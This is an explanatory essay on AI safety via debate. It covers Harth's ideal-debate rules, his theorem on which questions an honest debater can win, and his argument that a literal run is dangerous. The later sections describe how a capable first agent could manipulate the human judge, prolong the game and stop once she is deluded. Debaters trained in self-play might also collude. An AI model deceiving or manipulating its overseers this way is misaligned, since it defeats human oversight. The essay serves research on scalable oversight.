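# Can ideal debate be run as written? The danger in its rules and the changes that would make it usable

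## Debate with a judge and its idealised version

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI agents argue over a question in front of a judge, who decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worked out the first version at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Two years later, Rafael Harth defined a much stricter version that he could treat as a mathematical object, which he called ideal debate.

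### Answers too hard to check

Many AI systems learn partly from human ratings. A person scores the system's output, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. This works as long as the person can tell good output from bad. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how well she can do this. She can perform some tasks herself, and the system can copy her. She cannot perform others but recognises success when she sees it (their example is a robot doing a backflip). Then come tasks where she cannot judge even a finished answer with its reasons attached, because it is too complicated to follow or contains a flaw too subtle for her to notice.

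A second AI system could point out the flaw to the judge. But its criticism may rest on a mistake that she cannot see either, which something else would have to point out, and so on. In debate, two agents continue this exchange until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, explains the difficulty in terms of the training signal. The winner of a game of Go is always easy to identify, even when the players are far better than any human, but the quality of a long-term economic decision becomes clear only years later, much too late to train on. Someone has to estimate it in advance, and a supervisor who is less capable than the system would struggle to do this well.

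Researchers now treat this problem as part of scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors. Debate is one of several protocols proposed for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol in production.

### Stock debate, turn by turn

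Harth calls the 2018 game "stock debate". Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. Debate is used only for training, and afterwards the agent can answer questions without debating.

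In the standard example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would declare Bob the winner. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, so Alaska now looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure twice by now, each time without knowing the next fact. The debate therefore continues, however confident she is, until it reaches the limit or one agent resigns because it does not expect any further statement to change her mind.

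People chatting about holidays can change the subject, but a debater who does so loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Alice would have abandoned Alaska. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through that tree. Because each agent picks the replies that most damage the other's case, the outcome is evidence about the branches they didn't explore. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

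Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory to show how far such a judge could reach. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H answers questions alone, it covers the class P. If one agent gives H evidence x to check, H covers the class NP, the questions for which ∃x H(q, x) holds. If an opponent may then reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first agent needs an x that survives every possible reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still describes the game in these terms,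 but calls it only "tempting" to conclude that a human judge could supervise models that solve such problems.

With real judges, debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the 2018 paper states outright but leaves to experiment. The paper's own test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. Two agents who saw the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but on only 74.4% when the liar could switch between false digits during the game. Holding a debater to what it had already claimed therefore accounted for a good part of the honest agent's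 advantage, at least in this toy setting where no one can lie about a pixel.

Evidence from debates that use sentences instead of pixels is more mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one of its settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as judge fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

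### The discipline that stock debate asks of its judge

Stock debate puts few limits on what the agents may say, so keeping the argument on one path is largely the judge's job. Harth gives her two principles. Under the first, if agent X argues from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, and agent Y attacks one part of the step from B to C, X must defend that part and set the rest of the argument aside. If X changes the topic, the judge should end the game at once and declare Y the winner. Under the second, once the agents have narrowed the dispute to one small step and the judge has settled it, she should decide the whole debate by that step alone.

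One small step holding up can justify accepting the whole argument, because Y could have attacked any step and chose that one. If a strong opponent fails at the step it chose, it would presumably have failed at the others too. But a weak opponent may have missed a bad step, and then the inference fails.

The judge needs hardly any of this discipline in one example from the 2018 paper, because one of the agents only points. The task is to count the primes below some number. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to divide the claim between the two halves of the range, say four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points at the upper half, which contains only two. Alice divides again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points at the range from 12 to 15, then at the pair 14 and 15, then at 15. The judge only has to check that Alice's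 sums add up and, at the end, whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so thirty rounds are enough for a range of about a billion numbers.

### The rules of ideal debate

Harth turned this pattern into a general game. He was studying Factored Cognition, the hypothesis that people can keep breaking a hard question into easier ones until they can answer the pieces. Harth (2020) writes in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* that the research organisation Ought was already working on it empirically, and that he wanted to approach it through mathematics and epistemic rationality.

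Debate is built from explanations. An explanation for a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁, where sₙ₊₁, the implication statement, is the claim that s₁, …, sₙ together imply s. The full list trivially implies s, so anyone who disputes s has to dispute at least one statement in the list.

The game then runs as follows.

1. The input is a question in English. The first agent gives an answer and an explanation for that answer.
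2. The second agent points at one statement in the latest explanation.
3. The first agent either gives an explanation for that statement, which returns the game to step 2, or declares the debate over.
4. Once the debate is over, the judge tries to verify the statement that the second agent pointed at last. This is the final statement. If she succeeds, the first agent wins. If she does not, the second agent wins.

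The first agent must end the game after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the game could go on forever, because each explanation adds a new implication statement that the second agent can point at.

The verdict in step 4 puts the burden of proof entirely on the first agent, who does the talking. That agent loses unless the judge verifies the final statement, and being 80% confident in it does not count as verifying it. The judge does not choose between "true" and "false" or compare the two agents.

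Harth decided against giving the second agent a special move for denying that a conclusion follows from its premises, because he sees no sharp line between implications and other statements. For example, the existence of infinitely many primes follows from the axioms of set theory, so a debate about primes is technically about implications throughout, although most of its statements feel like ordinary facts. In ideal debate, the second agent points at an implication as it would at any other statement, and the first agent must explain it or stop.

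### A transcript about prime numbers

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are. The first agent answers that there are infinitely many and, following Euclid's proof, gives this explanation:

- A1: For any finite collection of primes, one can construct a prime outside it.
- A2: A1 implies that there are infinitely many primes.

The second agent points at A1. The first agent could end the debate here, and would probably lose. A1 is easy to understand, but a judge who has never seen the proof has no way of verifying it. Harth keeps these two things apart: the difficulty of a statement, in his sense, is how hard it is for this particular judge to verify, however plain its meaning. So the first agent explains A1:

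- B1: Take any finite list of primes, let P be their product and let q = P + 1. Then q has at least one prime factor. Call it p.
- B2: p is not on the list.
- B3: B1 and B2 imply A1.

The second agent points at B2, and the first agent explains again:

- C1: If p were on the list, p would divide P.
- C2: p divides q.
- C3: Any whole number that divides both P and q also divides q − P, which is 1.
- C4: No prime divides 1.
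- C5: C1, C2, C3 and C4 imply B2.

Now the second agent points at C3, and the first agent declares the debate over. C3 is the final statement. If d divides both numbers, then P = dk and q = dm for whole numbers k and m, so q − P = d(m − k), and d divides the difference. The judge is certain, and the first agent wins.

The judge has checked one line of school arithmetic. Nobody asked her whether C5 holds or whether A1 implies that there are infinitely many primes, although the second agent could have directed the game to either question. If the second agent had pointed to A2, the first agent might have explained that A1 would apply to a finite set of all primes and give a prime outside that set.

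A proof suits this kind of game about as well as anything can, because it divides cleanly into steps. Whether other questions divide as cleanly is unsettled. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight protocols assume one human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and treats as an open question how much breaking up a vague research task makes its parts easier to judge.

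### Statements and strings of words

The judge can assess B2, "p is not on the list", only if she knows which p and which list B1 introduced. Harth therefore insists that a statement is the claim its words make at that point in the transcript, given all earlier definitions, and not the words themselves. The same words can express different statements in different debates, and a very short string of words can express a lot.

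So the judge may have to read more than the final line. To judge C3, she needs to know that P and q are whole numbers and that q is P + 1. To judge C1, she would also have needed to know that P is the product of the primes on the list. Later statements tend to depend on more definitions, and one might worry that the judge will have to read the entire problem after all.

Harth replies that the first agent can hide most of the complexity. B1 says that q has a prime factor without saying which. If the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, then q is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. For a long list, finding a factor could take enormous effort, but the debate never needs one. If the second agent does not dispute that p exists, the debate involves only the properties of p that matter for the disputed statement. In a harder proof, the first agent might assert that a function with two useful properties exists,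 and if the second agent does not dispute it, pages of construction stay out of the transcript. This works only as long as the first agent keeps to one meaning for each term, which Harth's definition assumes.

That assumption is typical of ideal debate, which Harth meant as an object of analysis. Its agents are maximally powerful and can search through every possible explanation, while the judge remains an ordinary human. The game also leaves out the implementation details a working system would need. These simplifications let Harth prove a theorem about exactly which questions the game can settle. He did not propose that anyone run it as written, and suspected that doing so would end badly.

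| | Stock debate | Ideal debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Both agents, in turn | The first agent only; the second agent points |
| In what form | Short statements, with no fixed structure | Explanations, each ending in an implication statement |
| Who or what ends the game | The limit on statements, or an agent that resigns; for Harth also the judge, if an agent changes the topic | The first agent, after finitely many steps |
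| What the judge decides | Which agent said the most useful true thing | Whether she can verify the final statement; if she is unsure, the second agent wins |

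## What ideal debate guarantees and what it assumes away

Harth's theorem identifies the questions on which an honest first agent can win ideal debate. The proof is short, and most of the work goes into defining how hard a statement is and what it means for the first agent to have a plan.

### Difficulty and debate trees

Harth assigns each statement s a positive number d(s) that measures how difficult it is for the judge. The scale is arbitrary, so he sets 1 as the greatest difficulty she can manage. She can barely verify a statement of difficulty 0.9 and cannot verify one of difficulty 1.1.

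The numbers are specific to one person. Someone who had never seen algebraic notation could not have judged the debate about primes, no matter where it ended, and Harth accepts that not everyone is competent to judge.

Implication statements have difficulties too, because an explanation made of obvious facts is no use if the judge cannot see how they lead to the conclusion. Suppose the first agent can support an answer either with s₁ and s₂ or with s₃, s₄ and s₅. The model then contains a difficulty for each of these five statements and for each of the two implications, "s₁ and s₂ imply the answer" and "s₃, s₄ and s₅ imply the answer".

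A transcript shows only one route through an argument. But a first agent that can search through every possible explanation could also decide, before the game starts, how it would respond to every choice the second agent might make. Harth calls this plan a debate tree. The answer is at the root. For each statement the second agent might point at, the tree contains at most one explanation, even though many may exist. If it contains none, the first agent would end the game there. Harth also counts the answer alone as a tree, in which case the first agent states it and stops, betting that it is self-evident.

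Once the first agent has fixed its tree, it has no more decisions to make, and the second agent can choose any path down from the root. Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked on debate, similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has a tree in its head and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf.

### The value of the game

The judge only has to verify the final statement, so Harth defines the difficulty of a path as the difficulty of the statement where it ends. Assume for now that everything the first agent asserts is true. The second agent wants the judge to fail, so it takes the hardest path in whatever tree it faces. The first agent knows this and picks the tree whose hardest path is as easy as possible. Between two perfect players, a debate about the answer a therefore ends at a statement of difficulty

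V(a) = min over trees T for a of ( max over paths p in T of d(p) ).

The first agent wins if V(a) ≤ 1 and loses otherwise.

For example, an answer might have difficulty 4, which makes it too hard for the judge to verify directly. The first agent knows two explanations for it. In each list below, the last number is the difficulty of the implication statement.

- Explanation A has difficulties 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8. No further explanation exists for the statement of difficulty 1.8.
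- Explanation B has difficulties 0.8, 0.7 and 2.5. The statement of difficulty 2.5 has an explanation of its own, with difficulties 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7.

This gives the first agent four possible plans.

| The first agent's plan | Where the second agent can make the game end | Hardest final statement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the answer and stop | 4 | 4 | Second agent |
| Give A and stop | 0.6, 0.9 or 1.8 | 1.8 | Second agent |
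| Give B and stop | 0.8, 0.7 or 2.5 | 2.5 | Second agent |
| Give B and explain its hard statement | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.9 | First agent |

The smallest number in the third column is 0.9, so V = 0.9 and the first agent wins with B. After one explanation, B looks like the worse choice because its hardest statement has difficulty 2.5, while A's has difficulty 1.8. A first agent that looked only one explanation ahead would choose A and lose.

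Only the hardest reachable statement counts, so a tree with ten thousand easy endings is as good as a tree with three. This gives the first agent a reason to split explanations finely. But if it supports a conclusion with one long list, the implication statement at the end has to connect all the items, which may be too much for the judge to hold in her head. Harth shows how to fix this in a proof from linear algebra. His first version lists six claims and then a seventh, that the six together imply the result. His second version groups most of the six under one intermediate claim, so that the top-level implication statement connects only two things. The judge has to look inside the intermediate claim only if the second agent points to it.

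### The theorem and its proof

The value V(a) is defined through the choices of two agents. Harth's theorem describes the same winning answers without mentioning either of them.

Let D(0) be the set of statements that the judge can verify directly, meaning those with d(s) ≤ 1. For each k ≥ 1, let D(k) contain all of D(k−1), plus every statement that has an explanation consisting entirely of statements in D(k−1). So D(k) holds the statements that the first agent can reduce to directly verifiable ones in at most k successive explanations. Let D be the union of all these sets.

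In the numerical example, the statement of difficulty 2.5 is in D(1) because its explanation has difficulties 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, so the answer is in D(2) by way of B. The statement of difficulty 1.8 is in none of the sets, so A never helps. In the debate about primes, suppose the judge can verify A2, B1, B3 and C1 to C5 by herself. Then B2 is in D(1), A1 is in D(2), and the claim that there are infinitely many primes is in D(3).

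**Theorem (Harth).** For any judge and any set of questions with one correct answer each, an honest first agent can win ideal debate on all the questions if and only if all the correct answers are in D.

The proof is by induction on depth, the number of successive explanations on the longest path through a debate tree. A tree is winning if every path through it ends at a statement of difficulty at most 1. Harth proves that, for every k, the statements in D(k) are exactly those that have a winning tree of depth at most k.

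1. *Depth 0.* A tree of depth 0 is a statement standing alone. It is winning exactly when the judge can verify that statement directly, which is the definition of D(0).
2. *From the set to a tree.* Suppose the claim holds for k, and take a statement s in D(k+1). If s is already in D(k), it has a winning tree. If not, s has an explanation whose statements are all in D(k), so each of them has a winning tree of depth at most k. Put s at the top, its explanation beneath it, and these smaller trees beneath the statements of the explanation. The result has depth at most k+1. Whichever statement the second agent points at, the game continues inside one of the smaller trees, where every path ends within the judge's reach.
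3. *From a tree to the set.* Now suppose s has a winning tree of depth at most k+1. If the tree is just s, then s is in D(0). Otherwise the tree gives one explanation for s. The part of the tree below each statement in that explanation is itself a winning tree of depth at most k, because a bad path there would be a bad path in the whole tree. By assumption, each of these statements is in D(k), which puts s in D(k+1).

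This covers every finite depth, and a legal tree can have no other depth. Each explanation is a finite list, and the first agent must eventually end the game on every path, so every legal tree has a longest path.

Circular arguments fail under these rules. If the only explanation for s relies on t, and the only explanation for t relies on s, then each needs the other to be in D first, so neither can enter. In the game, the first agent could lead the second agent around the circle many times, but it would eventually have to stop at a statement that the judge cannot verify.

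### How much the theorem settles

The 2018 result about PSPACE makes a useful comparison, because Irving and colleagues can choose the algorithm that acts as judge to fit the problem. Harth's judge is a given person with given limits, and his theorem describes what debate can do for her. He also puts no bound on the number of steps except that it must be finite. (Irving and colleagues themselves call their complexity results "analogies only".)

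Harth's theorem doesn't establish how large D is for an actual human. It is an equivalence, so ideal debate can handle exactly those questions that an explainer can break down into pieces the judge can verify, but we still have to find out which questions those are. There is some reason for optimism about mathematics, because formal proof systems reduce every proof to a sequence of moves from a small fixed set. A judge who can check any single move could, at least in principle, work through very long proofs. Outside mathematics, much of the support for a claim doesn't logically imply it. Harth put the chance that ideal debate would work out at perhaps 60%, and added that nobody could test this.

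*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which a debater splits a claim into sub-claims and an agreed rule computes the truth of the claim from theirs. The simplest rule is AND, where the claim holds if all of its sub-claims hold. Harth's explanations use this rule. But the paper also allows rules such as a majority vote, under which a claim about statistical method might hold because most of the sound papers on it agree. A first agent in ideal debate could still make that argument, but it would have to name particular papers and be ready to defend each one.

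The theorem also relies heavily on the assumption that the first agent can search without limit. Harth shows this by comparing ideal debate with HCH, an idealised scheme in which a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of herself, who may do the same. Suppose an answer has a huge number of possible explanations, exactly one of them easy and the rest hopeless. Someone who tries a hundred at random will almost certainly miss the easy one, and so fail on a question that has a simple explanation. The first agent in ideal debate finds it because the definition allows it to look at all of them. Ideal debate therefore only requires that a good explanation exists, while HCH requires people to find it. Real debaters' ability to search is somewhere in between, and they need different protocols.

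### What happens to a lie

So far the first agent has told the truth. To model dishonesty, Harth adds a set of false statements and lets the first agent defend a false answer. He assumes that every explanation of a false statement s contains at least one false statement. This assumes little, because the statements in an explanation together imply s. If s is false, at least one of them must be false too, possibly the implication statement.

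For example, multiply the first n primes together and add 1. Is the result q always prime? It is not, since 30,031 is 59 × 509. Suppose the first agent nevertheless answers yes, and explains:

- F1: No prime on the list divides q.
- F2: If no prime on the list divides q, then q is prime.
- F3: F1 and F2 imply that q is always prime.

F1 and F3 are true. F2 is false, because no prime up to 13 divides 30,031 and yet it is not prime. The second agent points at F2, and the first agent explains:

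- G1: If q is not prime, some prime smaller than q divides it.
- G2: Every prime smaller than q is on the list.
- G3: G1 and G2 imply F2.

Again there is one false statement. G2 is false because the prime 17 is smaller than 30,031 but is not among the primes up to 13. The second agent points at G2, so the first agent is no better off than before.

Whenever the second agent points at a false statement, the next explanation contains another false statement for it to point at. Because the initial answer was false, a perfect second agent can ensure that the final statement is false no matter when the first agent chooses to stop.

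This is why letting the first agent decide when to stop does no harm within the model. If a dishonest first agent stops at a statement that is too hard for the judge to verify, it loses. If it stops at something simple, such as G2, the judge should notice that the statement is false, and the agent also loses. Continuing does not help either, because the second agent will find another false statement in the next explanation, and the rules do not let the first agent continue forever. An honest first agent benefits from choosing when to stop, because it can continue until it reaches a statement the judge can check, however deep that is. A fixed limit of k explanations would cut D down to D(k).

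### The gap in the guarantee

The argument about lies shows that the final statement is false, but not that the judge will reject it. Harth points out that his theorem covers only honest play. It gives a condition under which the first agent can win by being honest, but the same agent might also be able to win by being dishonest. If both were possible, the agent would presumably do whatever was easier or safer. He therefore regards the condition as necessary for debate to work, but perhaps not sufficient.

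A full guarantee has two halves, usually called completeness and soundness. Li and colleagues define both for their own protocol. Completeness means that if the original claim is correct, Alice, who defends it, can always win by decomposing every claim honestly and correctly, whatever her opponent Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol, whatever Alice does. Harth's theorem is a completeness result that also specifies exactly where completeness stops holding.

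If Harth also assumed that the judge never takes a false statement to be verified, he would have soundness as well. Every lie would then lose to a perfect second agent, because the final statement would be false and the judge would reject it. Harth has conflicting intuitions about whether a liar could fool a real judge. The liar would need a false final statement that looks simple and obviously true, which sounds extremely hard to find when the judge accepts only what she is certain of. But she might face a superintelligent AI, and that still sounds like doom to Harth, however rigid the rules.

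Some false statements look simple and obviously true, and finding them doesn't require superintelligence. The old puzzle about heaps of sand is an example. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. The conclusion is false. The second agent will point to the claim about adding one grain, but many people would call that claim obviously true, so the lie can win without anyone manipulating the judge. A stricter judge would refuse to verify anything that contains a word as vague as "heap", but then she would also have to refuse much of what honest agents say about medicine, economics or history. Li and colleagues similarly think one should be very suspicious of an argument that depends heavily on each piece of evidence when people can judge each piece only roughly. Harth's explanations always depend on each piece, since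 one false statement is enough to break them.

With a mechanical judge, the missing half of the guarantee can be proved. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a game that closely resembles ideal debate. Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either points at one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs or accepts the computation. The verifier checks only the gate Bob points at. If the circuit's inputs are right but Alice's final output is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, for the same reason that a false claim cannot have an entirely true explanation. The verifier cannot mistake a wrong gate for a right one, because it only compares three bits with a table.

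The game therefore gives the right result whether or not Alice is honest, as long as the honest side plays well. The verifier also reads very little. For a circuit with m gates, it reads about log₂(m) bits to learn which gate Bob is pointing to, plus three bits for the gate itself, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, like Harth, assume all-powerful debaters, but they fix the length of the debate in advance, and Alice writes out the entire computation instead of explaining only the parts that Bob disputes.

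The resemblance suggests that the structure of ideal debate is sound, and that it falls short of a full guarantee only because the final judge is a person. A verifier that looks up a gate in a table makes no mistakes about gates, but nothing in Harth's model establishes that a person would be as reliable.

### What the model leaves out

Harth himself lists what he left out when he turned debate into this game. Each omission removes something that his arguments need.

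One problem ideal debate assumes away is that agents may have motives beyond the game, such as bringing about more debates in the future. The formula for V assumes that the second agent cares only about making the first agent lose, and so always takes the path that is hardest for the first agent. The problem is more serious because debate trains a single system to play both sides. If that system wants something outside the game, both debaters may want it, and then the second agent has a reason to go easy on the first.

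Ideal debate also assumes away ambiguity. The argument about lies assumes that a statement keeps its meaning from one explanation to the next. In the false proof about q, "the list" means the first n primes, which makes F1 true and G2 false. Suppose the first agent lets the meaning shift, so that when it gives G2, "the list" means all primes smaller than q. G2 is then trivially true, and the judge verifies it. With that meaning, F1 would have been false for 30,031, but the second agent did not point at F1 and cannot go back. Harth notes that this problem motivates cross-examination, in which a debater has to answer questions about its earlier statements.

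He also left out weak debaters. Training may eventually produce very strong agents, but the protocol also has to work while they are still weak. A weaker first agent may miss the best explanation, which shrinks the set of answers it can defend. A weaker second agent may fail to point at the worst statement, which enlarges that set. In the numerical example, explanation A wins if the second agent overlooks the statement of difficulty 1.8. Harth did not know whether the two effects would cancel out, even in self-play, where the debaters are always equally competent. Any enlargement that lets in false answers is harmful. If the second agent misses the false statement and points at a true one, the false answer wins because the judge can verify the statement she is shown.

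The last omission is wireheading the judge, which means winning by manipulating her mind or situation instead of giving her a true statement she can verify. In the model, each statement's difficulty is fixed before the game begins, so nothing the first agent writes can change it. But a real judge reads what the first agent writes. Harth worries that the first agent could subtly delude her in the process, and that the second agent could not prevent this because it can only point at a statement.

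## The argument that playing ideal debate literally would be dangerous

In a few sentences, Harth warns that he strongly suspects running the literal game of ideal debate would be "a recipe for disaster", because the first agent could abandon the format and try to wirehead the judge. He gives his reasons partly in the definition of the game and partly in his comments on it, and together they form an argument with five premises.

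1. The first agent is extremely capable, and it writes free text to a human judge.
2. Only convention keeps the first agent to the format. The rules ask for explanations, but nothing stops it from writing something else.
3. The second agent can only point at a statement, so it cannot warn the judge.
4. The judge has no move until the first agent ends the game.
5. The game must end after a finite number of steps, but the rules set no maximum.

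Therefore the first agent can wirehead the judge and end the game once it has worked.

The argument also requires the first agent to have a reason to do this, and in Harth's model it does. Against a perfect second agent, a first agent with a false answer can win only if the judge accepts a false statement. An honest first agent is in a similar position if its answer is true but can't be broken down into pieces the judge can verify. In both cases, the first agent loses if it plays properly, and training rewards a win however the agent got it.

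### Taking the premises away

The premise about free text and a human judge matters most. If the human were replaced by a mechanical verifier like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, which compares three bits with a table, no message could affect that comparison. A very capable first agent with full control over the ending would then gain nothing from that control.

Or suppose that the judge is human but the first agent cannot write free text. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 paper, each message from Alice, the first agent, is a pair of numbers. She can lie about the numbers, but it is hard to see how they could stop the judge from adding correctly. If the first agent could write freely but was only as persuasive as an ordinary person, the judge would face the same danger that every jury already faces.

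Harth's wording suggests that the trouble starts when the first agent leaves the format. But enforcing the format would help less than one might expect. A program could reject any message that is not a numbered list ending in an implication statement, but checking whether each statement belongs in the list would be much harder. The first agent could still include a sentence that supports nothing, only for its effect on the reader. Preventing this would require restricting what a statement can contain, and then the text would no longer be free. The argument therefore does not need the premise about convention, as long as the permitted format leaves enough room for manipulation.

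The second agent's silence is a more serious problem. Its choice among four statements gives the judge two bits of information, but because it has to point at something on every turn, she can't tell a warning about a manipulative sentence from an ordinary challenge. She may also have read the whole message by then. If the second agent could speak, as Harth suggests it probably should, it could at least tell her what was going on.

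There is some evidence that hearing an opponent helps judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared how well human judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 after a debate and after consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Judges were significantly more accurate after debate, and the improvement was largest (15.2%) among those who held mainstream beliefs. Ideal debate falls between the two, because it has an opponent but the judge never hears it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from exposing manipulation, since the opponent also supplied its own arguments and facts.

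Harth also suggests letting the judge end the game early. This would help if she noticed the manipulation in time, but once it had succeeded, she would have no reason to stop. Limiting the number of explanations would reduce how much she reads, but it would not protect her from a first message that was good enough to manipulate her. It would also shrink the set of answers an honest first agent can defend.

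### What control over the ending adds

Letting the first agent decide when to stop is harmful only if it can also send the judge whatever it likes. If the judge cannot be fooled, a liar loses wherever the debate stops. Ending every debate after ten messages might not protect a judge who can be fooled by what she reads, but control over the ending adds to the danger because the agent can keep sending messages for as long as it wants and stop at whatever moment suits it.

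The first agent can prolong the game for as long as it likes. It never runs out of legal moves, because an explanation does not have to be easier than the statement it explains, and it doesn't get tired. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, says that one advantage AI systems have over human persuaders is that they can keep up a conversation for as long as the human partner chooses, but in ideal debate the human doesn't choose how long the game lasts.

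As a toy example, suppose that each message has a 0.5% chance of deluding the judge, independently of the others, and that a deluded judge stays deluded. (The 0.5% is made up and doesn't estimate a real risk.) After n messages, the chance that at least one has deluded the judge is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% for 10 messages, 39% for 100 and 92% for 500. The first agent can get as close to certainty as it wants by making the game longer while keeping it finite, so the rule that the game must end doesn't protect the judge.

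The result depends heavily on each message having the same chance of deluding the judge. If the chance halved with every message because the judge quickly became wary, the total would stay below 1% no matter how long the game lasted. If the chance for the nth message were 0.5% divided by n, the total over 500 messages would be about 3%. So a long debate is dangerous mainly if the judge stays about as easy to delude throughout.

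The first agent's ability to choose when the game ends matters if delusions wear off. Suppose each success in the toy example lasts for ten messages, counting the one that caused it. If a rule ends the game at message 500, only the last ten messages can affect the verdict, and the first agent's chance of success falls to about 5%. If the first agent can end the game as soon as a message works, its chance of success within 500 messages is still 92%.

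But this requires the first agent to know that a message has worked, and Harth's definition doesn't specify how it would know. The judge in ideal debate sends no messages. If she reads the transcript only after the game is over, the first agent can't time the ending to her reaction and has to guess in advance which transcript will have the desired effect. If she reads along and the first agent can observe something about her, such as how long she spends on each message, it can time the ending much better. A maximally powerful agent might predict her reactions well enough without observing her. For a weaker agent, the last step of the argument ("once it has worked") doesn't follow from the rules alone.

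### Two intuitions about the judge

Harth has the intuition that a judge who accepts only simple statements she is certain of is very hard to fool, which is reassuring, but he also has the alarming intuition that a human seems doomed in a battle of wits with a superintelligent AI. He expects the AI to play so cleverly that it only appears to follow the game's rigid structure.

These intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about the judge. The reassuring intuition assumes, as Harth's model does, that every statement has a fixed difficulty for the judge, and it concerns whether there are false statements she would accept in her normal state of mind. The alarming intuition concerns whether the first agent can change her state of mind, so that she feels certain of something she would otherwise have rejected or left undecided. A strict standard of certainty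 is good protection against weak arguments, but it is much less useful if the first agent can produce the feeling of certainty directly.

Harth proves the theorem about honest play, but he presents the danger only as something he strongly suspects. He gives neither a probability nor an example of a message that would do the damage. He thinks more structure brings stronger theoretical guarantees but also more worry about wireheading. He still thinks a practical protocol should stay as close to ideal debate as it can while addressing that worry.

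### AI systems against expert persuaders

When Harth wrote this in 2020, a superhuman persuader was largely hypothetical. Researchers have since compared AI systems with highly skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such comparison cited here, with four preregistered experiments covering 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

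In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems were commercially available models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

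| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | Lead of the AI systems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI systems still led by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, no individual human did better than the AI average once the analysis allowed for chance.

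The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared and it did as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. The rules of ideal debate limit neither the length of an explanation nor the speed at which the first agent writes, so the first agent would have the same conditions under which the AI systems beat the experts. Limiting both might remove the superhuman part of the advantage, but under those limits the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

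In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI raised it by 21.3%.

The effects on opinion were mostly temporary. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would be little help to a judge in ideal debate, because she gives her verdict right after the first agent stops.

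It is unclear how much of this carries over to verifying a final statement. An opinion about policy has no proof that the participant could check, and moving someone 13 points on a 100-point scale is far from making her certain. Giving away part of a bonus shows that persuasion can affect what people do with real money, but it is weak evidence about whether they can still recognise a false step in an argument. On the other hand, participants could answer back and could leave after the second exchange, neither of which the judge in ideal debate can do. The tested models were also far less capable than the maximally powerful agents in Harth's definition.

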